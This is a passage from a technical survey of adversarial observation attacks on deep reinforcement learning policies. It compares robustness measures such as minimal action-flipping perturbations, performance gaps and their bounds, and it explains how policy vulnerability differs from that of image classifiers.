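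b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σ_s p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief. The factor P(o | s′) is the probability that the adversary shows o when the true state is s′. For an adversary confined to the ball, it is zero whenever s′ is farther than ε from o. For example, when the agent that knows it starts in S1 plays A2, its belief moves from S1 to S2, and reports that are the same in every state never change its belief.

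The difficulty is that the agent doesn't know P(o | s′), the adversary's own rule. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, first define their objective as if the rule were known and approximate the belief later. They argue that earlier defences that maximise the worst case give up too much return when nobody is attacking, and that those that make the policy less sensitive reduce the number of successful attacks but not the damage from each one that succeeds.

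The quantity they propose to keep small is the adversarial counterfactual error,

V(s_o) − U(b)

where s_o is the observed state. V(s_o) is what the policy would earn if the observation were true and no adversary existed, and U(b) is what it can expect under attack, given the belief b. Take "always A1" in the three-state game, with "S2" as the observation and a 50% belief that the true state is S1. V is 100 and U is 50, so the error is 50. The error can also be negative. If the adversary reports S1 and the agent is sure that it is in S2, V is 0 and U is 100. This sets it apart from the performance gap, which compares two returns from the same true state and cannot fall below zero as long as the adversary is free to leave the observation alone.

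Computing the error directly is hard, so Belaire and colleagues replace it with a running sum δ of differences in reward:

δ(s_o, b) = r(s_o, a) − r(b, a) + γ E[ δ(s_o′, b′) ]

Here r(b, a) is the average reward for action a under the belief. They prove that δ differs from V − U by at most γKΞ/(1 − γ). K is the highest value of any state, and Ξ limits the total variation distance between two predictions of the next observation, one that trusts s_o and has no adversary, and one that uses the belief and includes the adversary. (Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event.)

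The bound is weak for the usual discount factors. With γ = 0.99 it equals 99KΞ, which exceeds K once Ξ passes about 0.01. If the environment is deterministic and the adversary moves every observation even slightly, the two predictions may not overlap at all, which makes Ξ equal to 1. Belaire and colleagues also use a Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the predictions are. Still, the case for δ rests more on their experiments than on this theorem. On simulated robots, Atari games and a driving task, they report better results than the leading defences of the time.

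To make the method practical, they compute the belief from the current observation alone, spreading it over the possible true states within ε of that observation. One of their constructions weights those states by how an attacker might have produced the observation. Using only the current observation makes δ easy to train with standard algorithms, but the resulting policy has no memory, so Zhang and colleagues' non-existence result applies to it again.

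### Budgets that link one step to the next

So far, the limit ‖ν(s) − s‖_p ≤ ε has applied to each step separately, whatever the adversary did before. Over 1,000 steps, the sizes of its changes can add up to 1,000ε.

In Atari, a per-step budget gives the adversary slightly more power than it appears to. Successive observations share three of their four frames, and the adversary may alter the same frame differently in each stack. Someone who tampers with the video feed can alter each frame only once, because it cannot be changed after it enters the stack.

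Some attacks use far fewer steps. Zhang and colleagues mention one by Lin and others from 2017 that alters only a subset of them, and Kos and Song's timed perturbations of the same year follow a similar idea. The general form is a limit on the sum over an episode. The adversary then has to plan its spending, so the value depends on the budget c that remains as well as on the state:

W(s, c) = min over ŝ of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) · [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) W(s′, c − ‖ŝ − s‖) ]

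The adversary minimizes over the observations in B(s) that use no more than its remaining budget c. It still faces an ordinary decision problem, whose states are the pairs (s, c).

Limiting the adversary's total budget, instead of its budget per step, can change which policy looks best. Suppose the adversary in the three-state game can make only k false reports. The ordinary optimal policy loses exactly one reward for each, and the adversary does the most harm by using them all at the start, which reduces the policy's value to 100 · 0.99^k. The value is still 90.4 after ten false reports, and it takes 69 to bring it below the value of the coin toss. Under the per-step budget, the same policy has a value of 0.

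Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, instead limit how fast the perturbation can change. They study constrained reinforcement learning, in which the policy must also keep a safety cost below a threshold. With p_t for the perturbation at step t, their condition is

‖p_t − p_{t−1}‖ ≤ ε̄_t, where ε̄_t = ε̄_{t−1} + α‖p_{t−1}‖

and α lies between 0 and 1. The perturbation can drift and build up but cannot jump. The limit ε̄_t never shrinks, however. Two perturbations inside a ball of radius ε differ by at most 2ε, so once ε̄_t reaches that figure the condition no longer restricts anything. With α = 0.1 and perturbations at the full radius, that takes 20 steps at most.

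A per-step adversary could produce any coupled perturbation that stays inside the ball, so a guarantee for the per-step worst case covers those perturbations too. Xu and colleagues say that existing defences collapse under coupled attacks. Where those attacks stay within the old radius, the defences were also unsafe against the per-step worst case, and earlier tests missed it. Xu and colleagues themselves estimate the worst safety cost by considering every action that some observation in the ball can trigger, without reference to the previous step.

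Slow change in the error matters more to an agent with memory. If a GPS reading is five metres off but its error shifts by at most ten centimetres between readings, the difference between two consecutive readings still gives the distance travelled to within ten centimetres. With independent errors of up to five metres, that difference could be wrong by up to ten metres.

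## How the ball is turned into a definition of vulnerability

Defining when a policy is vulnerable requires both the ball B(s), which limits what the adversary can do, and a measure of harm, either action flips or lost return. At the same radius, the same policy can look safe on one measure and highly vulnerable on the other.

### The smallest change that flips an action

Korkmaz's 2021 experiments find minimal perturbations with a method that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 for attacking image classifiers. Adapted to a DQN, the problem is

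ρ_p(s) = min ‖ŝ − s‖_p subject to argmax_a Q(ŝ, a) ≠ argmax_a Q(s, a)

Here ŝ is the altered observation, argmax_a picks the action with the highest estimated value, and ρ_p(s) is the size of the minimal perturbation. A state is vulnerable at radius ε if ρ_p(s) ≤ ε. If the search is limited to a ball of radius ε and no observation in it changes the action, the problem has no solution and the state is not vulnerable at that radius. Korkmaz's limit of 1/255 in l_∞ is the radius at which Zhang and colleagues had trained their certified policies.

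Korkmaz describes the search as targeting a given action, but the condition as written accepts any action other than the original. The two versions are easily reconciled by solving the problem once for each alternative action and keeping the smallest answer.

This measure doesn't require choosing ε beforehand. Once ρ_p(s) is known for a collection of states, we can count the share that are vulnerable at any radius. The calculation needs only the network and some stored frames, so the game doesn't have to run.

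ρ_p(s) does not measure what happens after the flip. The Q-values are the network's own estimates, so the new action may be as good as the old one or better. The measure also works only with a finite set of actions. A simulated robot receives continuous commands, and almost any change in its observation alters the command slightly, so the smallest change that alters the action is practically zero.

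### Measures of lost return

At radius ε, the performance gap is

gap_ε(s) = V^π(s) − Ṽ^π(s)

Ṽ^π is the policy's value under the worst adversary confined to balls of radius ε. The gap between the policy's value without an adversary and Ṽ^π is 0 at ε = 0 and cannot shrink as ε grows, because an adversary with a larger ball can still use every observation in the smaller one. The gap is defined for each starting state, and papers usually report the average.

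A policy can have a small gap and still perform poorly. Tossing a coin in the three-state game has a gap of 0 but is worth only 50. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy for Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, and could certify every one of its actions at an l_∞ radius of 1/255. It scored 30.0 with or without an attack, while their vanilla policy scored 34.0 without an attack and 0 under one. Most people would prefer the certified policy if an attack is likely, but the gap alone does not show that this policy scores four points less when there is no attack.

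Gaps are also hard to compare across games, because a loss of 40 points is total defeat in Pong and barely noticeable in a game with scores in the thousands. Korkmaz's 2023 paper therefore uses a normalised impact:

I = (Score_clean − Score_adv) / (Score_clean − Score_min)

Score_clean is the score without interference, Score_adv is the score with altered observations, and Score_min is a fixed minimum for the game. An impact of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the score fell to the minimum. In Pong, Carlini and Wagner's perturbations lowered the average score to −20.8. With a clean score of 21 and a minimum of −21, the impact is 41.8/42, or 0.995. In Time Pilot, the same kind of attack left the agent with 4,090 points and had an impact of 0.567. That implies a loss of more than 5,000 points, which is a smaller relative loss than in Pong.

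The denominator uses each policy's own clean score, and this can mislead when the policies differ in quality. Zhang and colleagues' results for the game Bank Heist include a policy that an earlier group had trained by imitation, which fell from 239 to 191 points under attack. One of their own policies fell from 1,245 to 1,006. With a minimum of 0, the impacts are 0.20 and 0.19, almost identical, although the second policy scored five times as much under attack. (It also faced the stronger attack, with ten gradient steps instead of four.)

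Impact also depends on which attack the researchers ran, so it is at best a lower estimate of the worst case. It can even be negative, although the true performance gap never is. One of Zhang and colleagues' policies for the game Road Runner averaged 44,638 points without an attack and 44,732 with one, a difference well within the noise.

Korkmaz's high-sensitivity directions combine a limit on the change with a threshold for the damage. In symbols, a function ξ(s, π) qualifies if

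P(s, s + ξ(s, π)) ≤ ε in every state s, and

return with ξ < δ · return without ξ.

Here ε limits a perceptual distance P called LPIPS, designed to match human judgements of how different two pictures look. LPIPS passes both pictures through an image network and takes the activations at several layers. It normalises the activations, weights each channel, squares the differences between the two pictures, averages them over positions in the picture and sums over the layers. This distance depends on the picture as well as on the change, so the same η can be a large change to one frame and a small change to another.

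Perceptual distances are therefore on a different scale from l_p radii. In Pong, Korkmaz measured an average perceptual distance of 0.61 for Carlini and Wagner's perturbations and 0.22 for the change in brightness and contrast that raises a pixel from grey level 100 to 210. A limit of 0.3 on these averages would allow the brightness change but exclude Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, whereas an l_∞ ball of one grey level excludes the brightness change and allows any perturbation of the kind Korkmaz collected in 2021. The definition limits the distance in every state, so an average below the limit is not enough to satisfy it.

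If we replace P with an l_p norm, the definition becomes a statement about the performance gap. A function that keeps inside the ball and pushes the return from s below δ · V^π(s) exists exactly when

gap_ε(s) > (1 − δ) · V^π(s)

With V^π(s) = 100 and δ = 0.9, that means a gap of more than 10. The threshold makes sense only when δ is below 1 and the return is positive. For example, if a poor Pong policy has an expected return of −10 and δ = 0.5, the threshold is −5, and the policy is already below it without any perturbation.

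### The verdict depends on the norm

How large a minimal perturbation is depends on p, and for a linear network we can work out exactly how. Suppose only two actions matter, and write g for the difference between their Q-values in the true state. Near s, a perturbation η changes this difference to g + w · η, where w is its gradient with respect to the pixels. To flip the action, the adversary has to bring the sum down to zero, so it needs w · η = −g. (At exactly zero the two actions tie, and any further change in the same direction flips them.)

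Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can achieve:

|w · η| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖η‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm l_q is called the dual of l_p. The dual of l_∞ is l_1, the dual of l_1 is l_∞, and l_2 is its own dual. Some η always reaches the limit, so the minimal perturbation is the gap in Q-values divided by the dual norm of its gradient:

ρ_p(s) = g / ‖w‖_q

If a single frame has 7,056 pixels, g = 0.5, and every entry of w is 0.02, then the l_1 norm of w is 141.12, its l_2 norm is 0.02 × 84 = 1.68, and its l_∞ norm is 0.02. For comparison, a second state has the same g, but one pixel has a gradient of 2 and all the others have a gradient of 0.

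| | l_∞ | l_2 | l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal perturbation, gradient spread evenly | 0.0035 | 0.30 | 25 |
| Minimal perturbation, gradient on one pixel | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Size of a uniform shift of 1/255 | 0.0039 | 0.33 | 27.7 |

At ε = 1/255 in l_∞, the state with the even gradient is vulnerable, because the adversary can make the two actions tie by moving 6,375 of the 7,056 pixels by one grey level each. At the same numerical radius in l_2 or l_1, the state is safe by a wide margin. In l_1, a tie would require a change as large as turning 25 black pixels white.

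Choosing comparable radii, as Huang's group did when they matched their budgets to a uniform shift, does not fully fix this. With those radii, given in the last row of the table, the state with the even gradient is now vulnerable in all three norms. But the other state is vulnerable only in l_2 and l_1. It is safe in l_∞ because its one important pixel would have to move by 64 grey levels. The two states also rank in opposite orders in l_∞ and l_1, which no rescaling of ε can change. The state with the even gradient is easier to attack in l_∞, by a factor of about 70, while the other is easier to attack in l_1, by a factor of 100.

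A similar problem can arise within a single experiment. Korkmaz's formula leaves p open, but the threshold of 1/255 is in l_∞, so the search has to stay within that l_∞ limit from the start. Suppose someone instead looks for the smallest change in l_2 and then discards every result above 1/255 in l_∞. Let one of the 7,056 gradient entries be 1 and the rest 0.02, again with g = 0.5. The smallest l_2 change moves the sensitive pixel by 0.13, or 33 grey levels, so they would discard it and count the state as safe. Yet moving every pixel by 0.0035, which is within the limit, also flips the action.

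With more than two actions, the smallest perturbation that changes the chosen action may not switch it to the runner-up. If the runner-up trails by 0.5 with a gradient whose l_1 norm is 141, and a third action trails by 1.0 with a gradient whose l_1 norm is 400, their l_∞ distances are 0.0035 and 0.0025. The third action therefore takes a smaller perturbation to trigger, even though its value is lower.

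Real networks are not linear, so g/‖w‖_q is only an estimate, and it gets worse with distance. If one can show that the dual norm of the gradient stays below some number L throughout the ball, then perturbations smaller than g/L are guaranteed not to close the gap between the two actions.

### Equal flips, unequal losses

The three-state game shows that the number of flips can be a poor measure of the damage they do. S1, S2 and S3 are at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the adversary can report any state within distance ε of the true one. The agent follows the ordinary optimal policy (leave S1, then stay), which has a value of 100 from every state when there is no attack.

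For ε below 1, the adversary can only report the true state. At ε = 1, it can report a neighbouring state. An agent in S1 then sees "S2" and keeps staying in S1 for no reward. An agent in S2 sees "S1" and moves to S3, losing one reward. Once the agent is in S3, the adversary can only report S2 or S3, and both reports make the agent stay and collect its reward. At ε = 2, the adversary can also report S1 when the agent is in S3, which sends the agent back to S1, where it remains stuck.

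| Starting state | Minimal perturbation | Value at ε = 1 | Gap at ε = 1 | Value at ε = 2 | Gap at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| S2 | 1 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| S3 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

S1 and S2 have the same minimal perturbation, but at ε = 1 the flip produces a gap of 100 in S1 and only 1 in S2. The share of vulnerable states along the unattacked path is also the same for both. An agent that starts in S2 stays there, and one that starts in S1 moves to S2 and stays, so each visits only vulnerable states. When ε rises to 2, the gap in S2 grows from 1 to 100 because S3, the next state after the flip, becomes vulnerable too. The flip in S2 itself is unchanged.

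The Q-values don't reveal the difference. In all three states, the right action is worth 100 and the wrong one 99, because the unattacked Q-function assumes that the agent will act correctly from the next step on. The missing information is where the attack leads. An identity that Kakade and Langford proved in 2002, and that Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) restate in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, supplies it. In this notation,

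V^π(s₀) − Ṽ^π(s₀) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( V^π(s_t) − Q^π(s_t, a_t) ) ]

where the states s_t and actions a_t come from a run under the worst attack. Each step contributes the shortfall of the action taken, measured by the unattacked values. From S1 at ε = 1, the agent makes a mistake worth 1 at every step, and 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. From S2 it makes one such mistake and then none. A count of flips on the unattacked path uses the wrong states and gives every flip the same weight.

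The identity also shows when the two kinds of measure must agree. If a deterministic policy has no flip within ε in any state it visits, every attacked episode is identical to an unattacked one, and the gap is 0. The converse is false, because a policy can have flips and still have a gap of 0. S2 is almost an example, with a gap of 1. A policy that draws its actions at random can have a gap even without flips, because an attack can lower the probability of the best action from 0.9 to 0.6 and greatly reduce the return while that action remains the most likely one.

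Results for trained policies fit this picture, though they don't prove it. On Road Runner in 2020, Zhang and colleagues could certify only 47.5% of the actions of their most robust policy at a radius of 1/255, yet a 50-step gradient attack left its average score unchanged. In Pong, another of their policies had no certified actions but kept a perfect score of 21 under attack. Some of the uncertified actions may have flipped harmlessly, and others may have been impossible to flip. The certification method is conservative, so it can fail to certify a safe action.

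### A bound on the performance gap

Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper connects the two kinds of measure with an inequality. It uses the total variation distance D_TV between the policy's action probabilities on the true observation and on an altered one. With finitely many actions, this equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it runs from 0 (the same probabilities) to 1 (no action in common). The inequality is

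max_s [ V^π(s) − Ṽ^π(s) ] ≤ α · max_s max_{ŝ in B(s)} D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

with α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|, where max|R| is the largest absolute reward. Zhang and colleagues used the inequality mainly to justify a training penalty on the distance.

Andam and colleagues state that the constant is wrong and replace it with

α = 2 · max|R| / (1 − γ)²

Both proofs start from a 2017 theorem by Achiam and others that compares the returns of any two policies. Here the two are π and the policy that results when the worst adversary alters its observations. Write D for the average distance between their action probabilities, weighted by the occupancy distribution of the unattacked policy. The loss has two sources:

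1. In the same states, the attacked policy earns different rewards. The expected reward in a state differs by at most 2 · max|R| times the distance there. The discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so this source contributes at most 2 · max|R| · D / (1 − γ).
2. The attacked policy drifts into different states. By the 2017 theorem, this contributes at most 2γ · max|R| · D / (1 − γ)².

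Over the common denominator (1 − γ)², the numerators are (1 − γ) · 2 · max|R| · D and γ · 2 · max|R| · D, which add up to 2 · max|R| · D. This gives Andam and colleagues' constant, and the corrected derivation is sound. Zhang and colleagues left out the factor 1/(1 − γ) in step 1, as if the differences in reward occurred only once.

Andam and colleagues call the error minor, and it is minor for the usual discount factors. With γ = 0.99 and max|R| = 1, the constant rises from 19,802 to 20,000. The relative increase is largest at γ = 0.5, where the constant rises from 6 to 8.

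The original inequality is nevertheless false as stated, and a small example is enough to break it. Let γ = 0.5. A safe action pays 1 and changes nothing, while a risky action pays −1 and leads to a state that pays −1 forever. On the true observation, the policy always plays safe. The ball contains one other observation, on which the policy takes the risky action with probability 0.1, and in every other state the adversary has to tell the truth. The unattacked value is 2. Under attack, the value satisfies

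V = 0.9 · (1 + 0.5 · V) + 0.1 · (−2)

which gives V = 1.27, so the gap is 0.73. The original bound is 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, which is too low, and the corrected bound is 0.8. If the risky action has probability x instead of 0.1, the gap is 8x/(1 + x) and the corrected bound is 8x. The two become equal in the limit of small x, so no smaller constant would work for all environments at this discount factor.

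This example also explains why the bound is so loose in practice. The only facts about the environment in the formula are its largest reward and the discount factor, so the constant has to cover environments in which one wrong action ruins everything that follows. In most games, a player can recover from most mistakes.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the gap cannot exceed 100. The bound is 20,000 times the distance, so it is informative only when the distance is below 0.005. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward lowers both returns by 50, which leaves the gap unchanged, but it halves max|R|. This lowers the constant to 10,000 and raises the threshold to 0.01.

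Such thresholds don't help with a greedy policy in individual states, because its distance in any state is either 0 or 1. If no perturbation changes the action in any state, Zhang and colleagues' inequality gives a gap of 0, which was already clear. If even one state is vulnerable, the bound is 20,000, which is 200 times the largest possible gap. In the game on the line at ε = 1, the bound is therefore 20,000 for all three starting states, while the true gaps are 100, 1 and 0.

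Andam and colleagues' version does somewhat better because it averages the distance over the states the policy visits instead of taking the largest value. For a greedy policy, the average is the discounted share of visits on which the worst adversary flips the action, and the bound is informative when that share is below 0.5%. At ε = 1, this version correctly gives 0 for an agent that starts in S3, since that agent never leaves S3.

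Policies for simulated robots usually add Gaussian noise to a command that the network computes, so the distance between the original and perturbed action distributions can take any value between 0 and 1. If a perturbation moves the command by d and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the distance is at most d/(2σ). To keep this bound below 0.005, no perturbation in the ball may move the command by more than 1% of σ. Without noise, any change in the command makes the distance 1, so Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to deterministic robot policies before applying the inequality.

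Andam and colleagues also derive a bound that takes some account of how costly mistakes are. It replaces the largest reward with the largest advantage, max|A|, where the advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state:

gap ≤ (average shortfall under attack) / (1 − γ) + 2γ · max|A| · D / (1 − γ)²

Its first term resembles Kakade and Langford's identity, but it averages over the states that the unattacked policy visits. The second term accounts for that substitution. For an agent that starts in S1 at ε = 1, the first term is 100, which equals the true gap, and the second adds 19,800. Almost all of the looseness comes from not knowing which states the policy will visit under attack, and finding out requires running the attack or solving for the worst adversary.

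## How this differs from vulnerability in supervised classifiers

For a single frozen frame, attacking a DQN is almost the same problem as attacking an image classifier. In both cases, the network's largest output determines the result, and the l_p ball and gradient methods are the same. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2020 that many techniques from robust classification apply to a DQN if its greedy action in the true state is treated as the "correct" label. Two earlier projects had already done this by training a new network to imitate a DQN's actions and using a certified defence designed for classifiers.

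A policy's vulnerability resembles a classifier's if we consider only whether a perturbation changes a single action. The analogy weakens from the second frame on, because the policy's earlier actions help determine each new frame.

### No correct label

The usual measure for classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects figures for 98 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. Each model was tested against the same four attacks on CIFAR-10 images, at an l_∞ radius of 8/255. The most robust model labels 93.6% of the unaltered images correctly and 75.28% of the attacked ones. The averages for all 98 models are 87.49% and 53.44%.

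These numbers measure correctness because every image has a label that doesn't depend on the network. The best model misclassifies 6.4% of the images without any attack, and the attacks make it misclassify a further 18.3%. A network that always answered "cat" would never change its answer, but its robust accuracy would be 10%, since one CIFAR-10 image in ten shows a cat.

Unlike a supervised classification dataset, Pong has no labels for the correct output, so an attack's effect has to be measured against either the policy's own greedy action or its return. If we only count how often the attack changes the greedy action, a policy that always moves the paddle up looks perfectly robust, and only its return would reveal how badly it plays.

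Researchers who attack classifiers choose ε small enough that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball, so a picture of a cat still shows a cat. There may be no such radius for a policy, because the ball around one true state can contain observations that are just as plausible in another state, where a different action is right. Suppose a car's GPS can be off by five metres. It could then report that the car is at a turning when the car is three metres before it or three metres past it. A policy whose action never changed under such errors would have to do the same thing in both places, so requiring this can conflict with good driving. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that some attacks make a task unsolvable even for a policy that is optimal against them.

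Without a label, it is easy to attack the wrong quantity. A classifier's label y stays fixed when an attack changes the image. When an attack changes a policy's observation from s to ŝ, the policy takes the action π(ŝ), but the value of that action depends on the true state s, so the attack should minimise Q(s, π(ŝ)). Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier attack followed the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) instead, and that the corrected version was more successful. Minimising the value estimate V(ŝ) is a similar mistake, because it finds an observation that resembles a bad situation, and the policy may still respond to it with an action that is right for the true state.

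### The cost of a flip

Robust accuracy counts every wrong label as one error. The cost of a wrong action depends on which action replaces the right one. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, criticise the common attack on DQNs for this reason: it pushes the policy away from its original action and may push it towards one that is nearly as good. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 2, a switch from the first to the second is a flip, but it costs only 0.1. They minimise the expected value of the chosen action instead:

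Σ over a of softmax(Q_actor(s + δ))_a · Q_target(s, a)

Many DQN algorithms keep two copies of the network, one that picks actions (Q_actor) and one that evaluates them (Q_target). The softmax turns Q_actor's outputs for the altered observation into probabilities, and Q_target supplies the values for the true state. In the example, this attack favours the action worth 2.

The harm an attack does also depends on where the agent is, as in the three-state game. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge, which is virtually impossible to cross when an attack removes almost all the information in the agent's observation. The agent can recover from the same attack in open country, where nearby states have similar futures.

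A policy can become more robust by taking another route, even if its network is just as easy to fool. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with two policies that both get home safely when there is no attack. One passes close to a bomb, so a very small deviation can ruin it, while the other keeps well away. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the environment, a factor that has no counterpart in classifying separate images.

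Robots pose a further problem because their inputs measure different things. All the pixels in an image share one brightness scale, but a simulated robot reports heights, angles and speeds, and an l_∞ ball allows the same maximum error in each. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, added a constant error to one reading at a time for a trained Hopper policy, which scored 3,548 without errors. The policy scored 3,584 with an error of 0.4 in the torso's angle, but only 415 with the same error in the torso's angular velocity. Zhang and colleagues normalise the readings before applying the ball, which puts them on a similar scale but does not account for differences in their importance.

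Chen and colleagues instead fix the largest acceptable loss of return and look for the largest set of perturbations that keeps the loss within that limit. The result is a box whose width differs between readings and changes from state to state. This ties the radius to performance, but the set is specific to one policy, so two policies no longer face the same perturbation budget.

### Attacks that plan ahead

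The error rate of a classifier is an average over images, so an adversary can attack each image separately and still reach the overall worst case. This doesn't work for a policy. Suppose the adversary can cause either of two wrong actions in the current state. One lowers the score by 5 points and leads to a part of the game where no perturbation in the ball has any effect. The other lowers it by only 1 point but leads to a corridor where the adversary can take away another point on each of the next 50 steps. An adversary that maximises the immediate damage takes away 5 points in total, while one that plans ahead takes away 51.

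*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a shift from perturbing single observations to training adversaries with reinforcement learning, and then to temporally coupled attacks, which did further damage to robust policies. A worst case computed frame by frame is therefore only a lower estimate of the harm an adversary can do.

When an attack occurs also matters, especially if the agent has memory. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents from the Dreamer family in *ARB4WM*. These agents learn a model of their environment and carry an internal state from one step to the next. On 20 simulated control tasks, the researchers altered every frame, half of the sequence, or occasional frames. Early or frequent perturbations did the most harm. An altered frame enters the internal state and can affect decisions after the attack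 has stopped. For a classifier that treats each image separately, the order of the test images makes no difference.

### Altered actions lead to other states

A classifier's test set stays the same whatever the classifier answers, but a policy that takes different actions visits different states. Robust accuracy therefore has no simple counterpart for policies. To certify a classifier's error rate, one counts the test images that have both a correct label and a certificate. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that an equivalent "certified reward" was impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks, because the dynamics and rewards are too complex. Their Pong policy was an exception, since they could certify its action in every frame of the run. (Later methods do certify the return, but for a randomly smoothed version of the policy.)

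If even a few actions lack a certificate, the certificates for the rest protect the agent less than their number suggests. Liang and colleagues observe that an action that looks safe now may still lead to states that are extremely vulnerable to later attacks. Even if 99% of the actions on the unattacked path have certificates, an attack that changes one of the remaining 1% can take the agent to states where no action has one.

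How far can the visited states shift? Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the total variation distance between the occupancy distributions of the unattacked policy π and the attacked policy π∘ν. For an l_∞ ball of radius ε it is

D_TV(d^π, d^{π∘ν}) ≤ γ · L_P · L_π · ε / (2(1 − γ))

The bound needs two Lipschitz assumptions, which limit how fast one quantity can change with another:

‖p(·|s, a₁) − p(·|s, a₂)‖₁ ≤ L_P · ‖a₁ − a₂‖₁

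W₁(π(·|s₁), π(·|s₂)) ≤ L_π · ‖s₁ − s₂‖_∞

Under the first, a small change in the action changes the next-state probabilities only a little. The second requires the policy to map nearby observations to similar distributions of actions, as measured by the 1-Wasserstein distance.

The proof starts with a single step, in which the adversary moves the observation by at most ε and so moves the action distribution by at most L_π · ε. The distribution of the next state then changes by at most c = L_P · L_π · ε / 2 in total variation. These changes can add up, so after t steps the attacked and unattacked runs can differ by up to t · c. The occupancy distribution weights step t by (1 − γ)γ^t, so the weighted sum of these differences is at most c · γ/(1 − γ).

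With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99c. If the attack shifts the next state's distribution by 1% at each step, the bound is 0.99, which allows the attacked policy to spend almost all its time in states that the unattacked policy never visits. For any c above 1/99, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

Chen and colleagues warn that their assumption about the dynamics often fails in continuous control. In a deterministic simulator, even two almost identical commands usually lead to next-state distributions that do not overlap, a problem that also weakened Belaire and colleagues' bound. The distance between the distributions is then 2 however close the commands are, so no finite L_P can satisfy the assumption. Chen and colleagues' bound is best read as a description of what drives the shift: the sensitivity of the policy, the sensitivity of the environment and the length of the horizon.

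Their own method has to work around the shift. To find their boxes, they average over the states that the unattacked policy visits, and add a penalty of strength α on how much the attack changes the action distribution. The loss can then exceed the chosen tolerance by up to

γ² · (max|A|)² / (2α(1 − γ)³)

With γ = 0.99, α = 0.1 and a largest advantage of 1, that is about 4.9 million, so the guarantee is not useful in practice. They used trial runs to set α separately for each environment and algorithm, and report that the losses in their experiments stayed moderately well controlled.

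### How errors compound

If a policy takes a wrong action on 1% of its steps, independently of what happened before, the effect on a task depends on whether the policy can recover.

If a policy is right 99% of the time at each step and a task requires 100 correct steps, its chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If a mistake loses only the reward for that step, the policy keeps 99% of the reward on average. Most tasks fall between these two cases. When every mistake is followed by k steps without reward, the long-run average reward is 99/(100 + k) of the maximum.

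| What a mistake costs | Share of the maximum, with 1% wrong choices |
|---|---|
| One wrong label (classifier, independent images) | 99% |
| The reward for one step | 99% |
| That reward and the next 10 | 90% |
| That reward and the next 100 | 49.5% |
| All remaining rewards in a 100-step episode | 63% |
| The whole 100-step episode | 37% |

The classifier in the first row also has only a 37% chance of labelling 100 images in a row correctly. But its score is an average, and one wrong label doesn't make the next image harder.

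These figures assume that mistakes fall at random, but an adversary can choose where they fall. Suppose a route of 100 steps includes one step on Schott and colleagues' bridge, and a mistake anywhere else does no harm. With one mistake per run, the flip rate is 1% wherever the mistake falls. A randomly placed mistake ruins 1% of runs, but an adversary can put it on the bridge every time and ruin them all.

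### Adversarial training copied from classification

Adversarial training is the main defence for classifiers, and all of the models in Bunzel's comparison use it. It somewhat lowers accuracy on unaltered images, where the most robust CIFAR-10 model scores 5.9 points below the best vanilla one. But it clearly works, so researchers tried it on policies early on.

The first reports were fairly positive. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes a 2017 algorithm that trained agents on adversarially perturbed observations and improved their robustness at test time. Also in 2017, according to Zhang and colleagues, Behzadan and Munir raised a Pong agent's score under attack from −21 to −5, though the agent still lost.

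Zhang and colleagues' own tests in 2020 went much worse. They trained simulated robots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for such tasks, and attacked half or all of the training steps. Each cell below gives the score without an attack, then the lowest score across five kinds of attack.

| Robot | Vanilla | Half the steps attacked in training | All steps attacked in training |
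|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 6 / 4 |
| Walker2d | 4620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | −113 / −115 |
| Humanoid | 5271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 141 / 113 |

The vanilla policies performed better under attack than the adversarially trained policies did without an attack. On Atari, a DQN trained with attacks on half of its frames scored 10.1 in unattacked Pong, compared with 21 for a vanilla DQN. Under a ten-step gradient attack at a radius of 1/255, it scored −21, which is the lowest possible score and the same as the vanilla DQN's. In Freeway, its score fell from 25.4 to 0 under attack.

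One likely cause is how a policy gets its training data. When a trainer alters an image of a cat, neither the label nor the next image changes. But when a trainer alters the observations of an agent that is still learning, the agent acts badly and ends up in bad states, which it then has to learn from. According to Schott and colleagues, the agent may never solve the task, and so lose the reward signal it needs to improve, or it may get stuck in a poor region of the environment. The aim is also less clear than in classification, since a memoryless policy that is best in every state may not exist.

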